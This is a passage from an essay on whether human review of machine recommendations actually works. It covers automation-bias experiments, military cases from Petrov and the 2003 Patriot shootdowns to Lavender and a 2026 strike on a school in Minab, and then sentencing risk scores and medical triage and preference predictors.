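The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and in 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

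Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They had seen each image for less than a second and could not look again, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. When you are unsure, it makes sense to defer to a partner you think is more reliable. Their mistake was to believe without evidence that the robot was competent, since nobody had told them which answers were right.

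A guard with a live camera might do better because she can look again. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested people who usually had the means to check the recommendation they received. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

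Knowledge of AI affected how people used the algorithm's advice. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about what it can do, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

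These differences are modest. The figures count every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so experienced people might have ignored more good advice as well as more bad. The figures also include cases in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so they cannot be compared with the rates for the random robot, which cover only disagreements.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft for themselves, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes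 to AI.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. A good reviewer should care whether an adviser has been tested. But the researchers cannot show that military training caused the difference between the groups, because the cadets had chosen a military career and took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

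The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that the researchers also counted people who had given the right answer from the start, so the figure does not measure how often people rejected a useful correction.

### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

Two recent military studies found no sign of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*.

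*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an automated system. The gap was especially large when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

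It is still the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. But a lower approval rate shows caution and does not necessarily show that soldiers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. The extra detail is helpful if it lets them see which recommendations deserve approval, but wrong recommendations can be detailed too.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed Australian trainee officers short films in which someone approached or walked past a colleague and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The trainees played a gunner guarding the colleague from 500 metres away and had to decide whether to shoot. Labels like those from image-recognition software were correct in some films, wrong in others, and absent from the rest.

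The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 trainees. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred and darkened them for another 27 trainees. They again found no significant effect, though a test with only 27 people could have missed a moderate one.

For a man in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers estimated from their model that trainees would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time if he held a camera. In the darker films, the second figure fell to 20 per cent. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape explains the low figures. The trainees did not defer to the machine, but they also did not decide significantly better when its labels were correct, even though they had room to improve.

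Researchers have mostly asked experienced officers about trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. We cannot infer from an officer's stated trust whether she would notice a mistaken target.

### Counting the mistakes that get through

Suppose the system at the fence recommends 1,000 shots and 100 are wrong. The number of wrong recommendations that pass depends on the share the reviewer catches. The last column of the table shows how many of the 900 correct recommendations a reviewer would reject if he caught the same share by refusing at random.

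| Share of wrong recommendations caught | Wrong ones caught | Wrong ones that pass | Good ones lost by refusing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 720 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 360 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 90 |

A guard who rejects 40 of 100 wrong recommendations to shoot may have shown no judgement. If she also rejected 360 of 900 good ones, she did no better than someone who rejected four in every ten at random. We need both figures to know what a reviewer adds.

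Suppose a careful guard rejects 80 wrong recommendations to shoot and 90 correct ones. She saves 80 people from being shot by mistake but lets 90 real attackers come closer. If one in ten of those attackers kills one person behind the fence, 9 people die because of her caution. If all of them do, 90 people die, which is more than she saved. So an army cannot choose the right degree of caution without estimating what happens after a guard refuses to shoot.

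The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky illustrates this by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If a tenth of those 50 were wrong and reviewers caught 80 per cent of the errors, one wrong target would still pass review each day. That would be 365 a year, more than three times the number of targets the human-led process finds.

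### Testing oversight before relying on it

The West Point results make it plausible that training would raise the catch rate. Having the guard record her own judgement before she sees the machine's might also help, and would at least show when she changes her mind. But participants in the random-robot experiments recorded their judgements first and still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

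Making people think for longer may work better. Holbrook and colleagues report that Zana Buçinca and her colleagues reduced overreliance on AI with techniques that prompt analytical thinking, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears or providing advice only on request. But that study was about planning healthy meals, and a guard facing an attacker may not have time to deliberate.

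In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He also argued that such policies create a false sense of security and make the sellers of a system and the officials who adopt it less accountable for the harm it does.

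Green proposed that an agency should have to show that its use of an algorithm is justified, and that its planned form of oversight works, before it relies on either. He also proposed that the public should then be able to review the evidence. The newer military studies are evidence against the claim that reviewers always defer to machines, but they strengthen the case for his proposal. Reviewers deferred to a robot that gave random advice about two-thirds of the time, while Australian trainees seemed to take little notice of labels, so an army cannot assume that its own reviewers will behave like either group.

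Airports test their screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. An army could mix wrong recommendations into realistic exercises in the same way, and measure how many its guards catch and how many correct ones they reject. It would have to repeat the test after the guards had used the system for months, because by then they might trust it more or be out of practice.

### Mercy and mistakes

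These experiments test whether reviewers get the facts right. Someone who identifies an aircraft from the shape of its tail sees no person, and participants in the simulated drone mission saw only places marked with symbols. They were less willing to change their first identification when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. That reluctance is encouraging, but the participants had no particular person to recognise.

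The Australian films did show people, but the researchers counted every failure to shoot someone holding a gun as an error. A trainee who saw that the gunman was a terrified boy and held fire would have lowered the score, although the law of war allows such mercy.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, came closer to testing moral judgement. After 62 American cadets had worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, they faced an imaginary choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, with almost equal proportions in the robot and human groups. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

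Cadets could reasonably change their minds after hearing a good argument, and both recommendations had some merit. But those who switched and then switched back may have been following the latest advice instead of weighing it. The choice was also between millions of anonymous deaths, so it tested how the cadets compared numbers of lives, not how they responded to an individual.

Researchers could test whether a machine affects recognition by showing soldiers people they may lawfully kill, with and without a correct recommendation to fire, and counting how many they spare. If soldiers who saw the words "enemy confirmed" stopped looking at a boy's face, the machine would have taken away his chance of mercy even though it identified him correctly.

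## What human approval did in real strikes

In experiments, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many a reviewer catches. In war, errors often become clear only after people have died, and armies publish little about how they approved particular strikes. We can still ask what the person reviewing a machine's output saw, how long they had, what they could refuse, and who was accountable for the result.

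### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A screen displayed warnings that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

Petrov had only a few minutes, because the missiles would arrive in less than half an hour and the Soviet leaders would need time to respond. The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. But Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that staff who checked the satellite pictures had seen no missile, although the rules required him to go by the computer. He also thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. He telephoned headquarters and reported a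 malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the alarm.

Petrov later said he was never sure and had put the odds at about even. Unlike the guard who sees only a red square, he had a second source of information, knew enough about nuclear strategy to find the computer's report implausible, and had a job that allowed him to say he did not believe it.

Nobody can know whether Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war by himself, as people sometimes say. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the 1983 missile alarm. Russia told the United Nations in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a war in this way, because the military would have needed confirmation from several systems.

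Petrov succeeded by catching an error. He reasoned about whether the missiles existed, and an officer who cared nothing for American lives could have reasoned the same way. The number of people who might die gave him a strong motive to think hard before he passed on the alarm, but the case does not show that he spared anyone he believed he was entitled to attack.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire at aircraft and incoming missiles, killed three airmen on their own side. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

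The soldiers who fired at the Tornado saw it as a symbol on a screen. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, so they believed it was heading for them. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that they had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a better picture of the air traffic around them.

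The operators could have refused to fire. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had represented a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

It is doubtful whether anyone decided to fire on the Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order a shot. The battery was in automatic mode and launched two missiles. The officer had the authority to hold fire but did not know that his order had removed the last thing preventing a launch.

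In a later review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 allied flights during the main fighting and only nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. If the system had misclassified one flight in 4,000 as a missile, crews would have had about ten false alarms, more than the number of real attacks. Crews that trusted every alarm would have been wrong more often than right, even though the system classified almost every aircraft correctly.

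### Lavender

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile might have been about to hit them. Israeli army officers in the Gaza war reportedly reviewed people as potential targets just as quickly, even though the officers were not in danger from them.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

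One of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day, and thought he contributed only a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups did not use women as fighters, so a woman on the list was a mistake. He could reject a target, but on this account he had almost nothing to base a rejection on.

The officers also said that the army had checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If this rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Some of those wrongly listed were reportedly men who shared a militant's name, and a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would have approved all of these men.

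The army disputes this account. It said that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists, that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are first-hand and broadly agree with each other, but readers cannot check who they are or how typical their experience was. The army has not published records of how long analysts spent on each file, which would help to settle the matter.

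The 20-second figure is plausible at least in that carefully reviewing so many people would take a very long time. The table shows the hours one reviewer would need.

| Time spent on each review | 1,000 reviews | 37,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 206 hours |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 12,333 hours |

Forty-two people working eight-hour shifts could review 1,000 targets in a day, spending 20 minutes on each. An army that allows 20 seconds per target has therefore chosen to use fewer reviewers or to attack more targets than its reviewers can examine properly. But extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look for information missing from the file.

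### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers had been calling parents to collect their children because the war had begun. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The county prosecutor's final death toll was 156, down from an earlier 168.

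The Pentagon began an investigation in March but had not published it by late September, so much of what we know about how the military approved the strike comes from anonymous officials. Many of them spoke to Bloomberg for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

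The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The military's records still classified it as an IRGC facility, although it was easy to see that the site had changed. By 2017, the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

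At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained in place. The *New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. This is puzzling because the commercial image showing the football pitch was even older.

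### What the reviewers knew

Lawyers, imagery specialists, commanders and launch crews normally take part in an American strike of this kind, and any of them could in principle have objected. But The New Indian Express reports that, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, confidence in the site's military classification stayed high at each stage. Several people checking the same mistaken record are not much more likely than one to catch the mistake, because none of them has a new reason to doubt the record.

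In July CNN reported that the targeting system had carried warnings that some records on Iran were out of date and needed review. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, three anonymous sources told CNN that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so to move faster, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the Iranian school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

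Both accounts can be true if the later reviewers never saw the warnings, or had seen so many that they ignored them. But the accounts have different implications for blame. A lawyer whose file presented wrong information as certain was badly informed, while a commander who read that the record was out of date and still approved the strike chose to risk the lives of whoever was there.

Staff had only days to assess and approve the more than 1,000 targets that American forces hit in the first 24 hours, because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack. Officials said software cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Nobody has published how long anyone spent assessing the school.

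Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance differs from responding to an attack. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming towards them. No attack was coming from the school, and the United States had chosen when the war would start.

### What people expected of Maven

The process centred on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets and plan attacks. Planners entered the school's site into Maven under its old classification, along with many other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day.

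Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though officials said it was unclear why they expected this. If these staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record had been checked, they made a mistake much like the errors of omission in automation bias experiments.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Another anonymous source said that after the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The check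 that staff had expected was therefore technically possible, but this does not show that Palantir had promised it.

No report shows that software chose the school by itself. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials say that people had fed Maven old data. This explains how the mistake began, but the software could still have made the strike on the school more likely if its speed allowed the military to approve more targets than anyone could check.

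### The review that did not happen

After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration expanded teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. The teams could map the civilians around a target, estimate how many were present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by about 90 per cent, reducing Central Command's from ten people to one.

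No member of the team reviewed the school. The rules did not require a review, although such reviews had become routine. Officials attributed the lack of review to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 20 minutes each would take ten people a little over four working days, or one person more than eight weeks.

The officials did not know whether a review would have prevented the strike. A specialist who consulted only the main database would have seen the same classification as everyone else. But she would have started by asking who might be inside the building, whereas a targeteer asks whether it is worth hitting. Her question would have given her a reason to look at a recent picture, which would have shown a playground.

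A reviewer who believed that the building contained only IRGC sailors could care a great deal about children and still approve the strike. But giving proper weight to people's lives includes trying to find out whether anyone is there, just as someone about to demolish a house should look inside first. A human approved the strike, as Asaro's principle requires, yet anyone who believed the record and checked no further gave the children no consideration as persons.

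### The UN mission's findings

In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts also concluded that the missiles hit the building they were meant to hit, in which case greater accuracy would not have saved anyone.

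The mission said that American forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted "recklessly". This is a more serious charge than carelessness because recklessness involves knowing of the danger. The charge would be easier to support if CNN's sources are right about the warnings.

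The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than a criminal court's standard of proof, and its findings are not binding. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Lack of intent does not rule out the alleged recklessness, because a person can be reckless about hitting a school without meaning to hit it.

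### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an accident can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them about a valve.

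Petrov's superiors treated him similarly even though he had been right. They reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm. He thought they did not reward him because that would have meant admitting that the people responsible for the satellite system had failed.

The Patriot crew could easily have become a moral crumple zone, since they had fired on a friendly aircraft when they could have waited. But the British inquiry found that the system's classification rules, the crew's training and problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also contributed. An investigation can therefore avoid the unfairness Elish describes by asking why the operator's choice seemed reasonable at the time.

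With Lavender, the army insists that analysts examined every target independently, which would make them responsible for any mistake they approved. If an analyst had only 20 seconds and a name, holding him responsible would be unfair, because the officers who set the pace and decided how much checking was enough had far more influence over how many mistakes got through.

The United States has not publicly held anyone responsible for the Minab strike. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly while it was investigating. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand from Congress, this time for the inquiry's findings. Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry had by then been nearly complete for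 some time.

Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a panel in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". Holding a commander responsible would satisfy Kuipers's rule that a human must be responsible for whatever a machine does. But if the commander who signed the order had received a high-confidence file and no warning, blaming him alone would protect the people who demanded 1,000 targets in a day, cut the civilian-harm team or left the analyst's note where no planner would find it. Spreading the blame among everyone could protect them just as well, because no particular person would then have to answer to the families.

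The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Trump had told Fox News in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

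## Sentencing and medical decisions that cannot be undone

The children in Minab had no chance to tell the people planning the strike that their building was a school. A defendant can usually speak to the judge before sentencing, and a conscious patient can speak to the doctor. Courts have therefore had to work out what it means to take account of a particular person, which American law requires in death-penalty cases.

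### The mandatory death sentence in Woodson

In 1974 James Woodson waited in a car with a rifle while two other men robbed a shop in North Carolina and one of them shot the cashier dead. Woodson had been drinking heavily. According to the prosecution's evidence, one of the robbers, Luby Waxton, had hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come. State law required a death sentence for everyone convicted of first-degree murder, so once the jury had convicted Woodson, nobody could consider any of this when sentencing him. The other robber, Leonard Tucker, had carried the money out of the shop. The prosecutor let him plead guilty to lesser charges, and he got 20 to 30 years.

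In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the state's mandatory death penalty for first-degree murder by five votes to four. Three justices in the majority wrote that a process ignoring a person's character, record and circumstances treats convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and leaves no room for "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". They based the duty to consider the individual on respect for humanity and the finality of death, and limited it to death-penalty cases. In other cases, they thought individual sentencing was usually wise policy but not a constitutional requirement.

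Only three justices had endorsed this reasoning, because the other two in the majority opposed every death sentence. The court later adopted it, and in 1987 a majority struck down a mandatory death sentence even for prisoners who committed murder while already serving life without parole.

According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*, the 1976 ruling saved Woodson and 120 others on death row. Woodson left prison in 1993 and was preaching to prisoners by 2009.

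People can sometimes resist a rule like North Carolina's. The three justices noted that American juries had often refused to convict people who were clearly guilty when conviction carried an automatic death sentence. A computer that applied the rule would convict them every time. But the juries' mercy was uneven, and nobody could review it, because a jury that acquits does not have to explain its verdict.

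Four years earlier, the court had struck down death-penalty laws because they gave juries no standards, and North Carolina had responded by making the sentence mandatory. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in Woodson, complained that an identical defendant convicted on identical evidence could still be sentenced to death in Georgia, whose law guided the jury's discretion. The court required both consistency and attention to the individual, which can conflict. Justice Harry Blackmun, who had also dissented, concluded in 1994 that no procedure could achieve both, and said he would no longer vote to uphold any death sentence.

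### Would a risk score or a language model breach the same duty?

A fixed rule breaches the duty whether a person or a computer applies it. Woodson would be no better off if a clerk, rather than a computer, read the verdict and wrote "death" beside his name. His case involved no machines, and the justices objected to how much the process left out.

A risk score uses more information about the individual, but only the facts its designers chose, and only to predict what he will do next. Waxton's threat affects how much we should blame Woodson, even if it doesn't help predict whether he will commit another crime. So a court that executed everyone above a certain score would breach the duty. A court may still consider a prediction along with other evidence. On the day they decided Woodson's case, the justices also upheld a Texas law that made juries consider whether a murderer was likely to be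 violent in future.

A language model is harder to classify because it can read the whole file. It would probably mention the threat and explain why it matters. If considering someone means only that relevant facts can change the result, a model may be able to do it. But the three justices referred to compassionate factors, and someone who agrees with Weizenbaum about judges will say that a computer cannot respond to them with compassion.

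In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an imaginary war-crimes appeal, in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. On a question of law, the model may have been the better judge, since the law should not change with how likeable the defendant is. In sentencing, however, the court should often consider the facts that make a defendant sympathetic. The finding comes from one case and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones.

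### Risk scores in State v. Loomis

The best-known American decision on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates people's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

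Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that the judge had sentenced him based on data about groups. He also objected to the program's use of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It said he had seen the scores and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as the entry showing 12 arrests. It also thought that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate.

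The court nevertheless restricted what judges may do with the scores.

| A judge may use a score to help decide | A judge may not use a score |
|---|---|
| Whether a low-risk offender can avoid prison | To determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Whether someone can be supervised safely in the community | As the deciding factor on that question |
| The conditions of probation or supervision | To determine how severe the sentence is |

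The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minorities as high-risk. It must also include warnings that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

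These limits are hard to keep apart in practice. If a judge relies partly on a score to conclude that a man cannot live safely in the community, the score has helped send him to prison. The trial judge in Loomis did more or less this, but later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that he had given the score little or no weight. Yet nobody can be sure what he would have decided if he had never seen it. In the experiments on automation bias, even people who had recorded their own answer first often changed it when a machine disagreed.

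In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a commentary on the case, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

The objection to group data is partly right. If 60 of every 100 people with Loomis's score reoffend, the score cannot show whether he is among the 60 or the 40. Wisconsin's corrections department admitted that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent. It expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases. But a judge who expects a man with 12 arrests to be arrested again is also generalising from a group, the defendants she remembers.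 She is better placed than the program only if she listens to what is different about this man and can change her mind.

### Guidance to judges since 2025

Courts have since had to decide how far judges may use language models. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred lower-court judges in the state from using AI tools to reach findings or decide cases. Interim guidance issued that month for American federal courts cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. In England and Wales, guidance revised in 2025 makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their names and advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis.

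That October, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a senator that members of their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders. Their signatures on them had not shown that anyone had checked the text. Kerala's rule would forbid a judge from letting a chatbot choose a sentence, but a defendant also needs to know that the judge has read his file.

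### Scoring patients for scarce ventilators

Guidelines that New York State published in 2015 set out how hospitals should allocate ventilators when there are too few for the patients who need them. Staff first exclude patients who are very likely to die soon even with a ventilator. They then score how badly six of each patient's organ systems are failing on the SOFA scale, which runs from 0 to 24. A triage officer who is not treating the patients assigns priority by score, with random selection between patients with equal claims. Staff repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours, and may take a ventilator away from someone who is not improving.

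If ten of the patients have an 80 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator and the other ten have a 40 per cent chance, treating the first group saves about eight people and treating the second about four. The justices in Woodson required courts to consider a person's character and history, but a triage officer would be wrong to consider these, because patients do not have to deserve their ventilators. A triage officer who ignores who is charming or well connected may show everyone more respect than a doctor who follows his sympathies.

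That defence works only if the score measures the right thing for everyone. Researchers developed SOFA to describe organ failure, not to ration treatment, just as COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues reported in 2021 that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death, which could wrongly give some of them lower priority for treatment.

Some rules also excluded whole classes of people. A 2010 plan in Alabama described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators. Disability groups complained in 2020, and after the federal government intervened, the state agreed to no longer use the plan. Like North Carolina's law, the plan treated membership of a class as enough to decide whether someone lived. In 2020, the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo argued that hospitals should score everyone instead of excluding groups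 in advance, partly because exclusions suggest that some lives are not worth saving.

New York's guidelines let patients or their families appeal before a decision takes effect, but only by claiming that staff applied the criteria wrongly. A daughter could point out that someone had misread her father's blood test, but she couldn't argue that he should have priority because he has young children. This limit seems defensible. If doctors heard every argument about who deserves priority, patients without articulate relatives would tend to lose, and some patients would die before the doctors reached a decision.

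### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Many decisions to continue or withdraw life support concern patients who can no longer speak and have left no instructions. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, but relatives often get it wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients answered hypothetical questions and their chosen or next-of-kin decision-makers tried to predict the answers. The decision-makers were right 68 per cent of the time.

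Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", a program that would estimate what a patient wants from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own emails, social-media posts, medical records and other writings, if she had agreed to this while she was well. Relatives and doctors could then use the model to estimate which treatment she would have chosen. Earp and colleagues had not tested such a system on patients.

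The strongest argument for using a model to predict a patient's wishes is that more people might get the treatment they would have wanted. If a predictor were right 80 per cent of the time, 120 more patients in every 1,000 would get that treatment than if relatives decided alone. A son may confuse his mother's wishes with his own, or be unable to face letting her die. He may also suffer for years from having decided. Wendler and Rid found in an earlier review that making these decisions had a lasting emotional effect on at least a third of relatives. Using the mother's own words in the model might also keep the discussion on what she cared about.

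An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish mistakes that can be corrected from those that cannot. If a predictor wrongly predicts that a woman wants treatment, her doctors can stop it later, although she may suffer in the meantime. If it wrongly predicts that she wants to die, nobody can correct the mistake after her death. So a predictor that was right more often than relatives could still be worse if more of its errors were irreversible.

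The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the original proposal on the grounds that facts about what similar people want are the wrong kind of evidence about a particular patient. His objection resembles Loomis's complaint about group data. A model trained on the patient's own writing largely avoids this objection but raises others. People write to impress their friends, and they change their minds. The model might imitate how she wrote about death but wrongly predict what she would choose when facing it.

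Some people object that even a perfect prediction of someone's choice cannot replace her making it. For example, knowing for certain how a neighbour will vote does not entitle us to fill in her ballot. They think that respecting someone includes leaving some decisions to her, and that we fail to do this if we treat her decision as a fact to be discovered from data.

But a relative's guess is not the patient's choice either, so the objection counts against the predictor only if the relative has some authority that the predictor lacks. He does if she appointed him, because appointing him was her own choice, and she may have cared more about who decided than about whether he guessed correctly. She could give a predictor similar standing by agreeing to its use and saying how much weight it should have. If she did neither, the relative's guess and the predictor's are both only evidence of what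 she would have wanted, and her doctors should prefer the better evidence.

### How people judge decisions by machines

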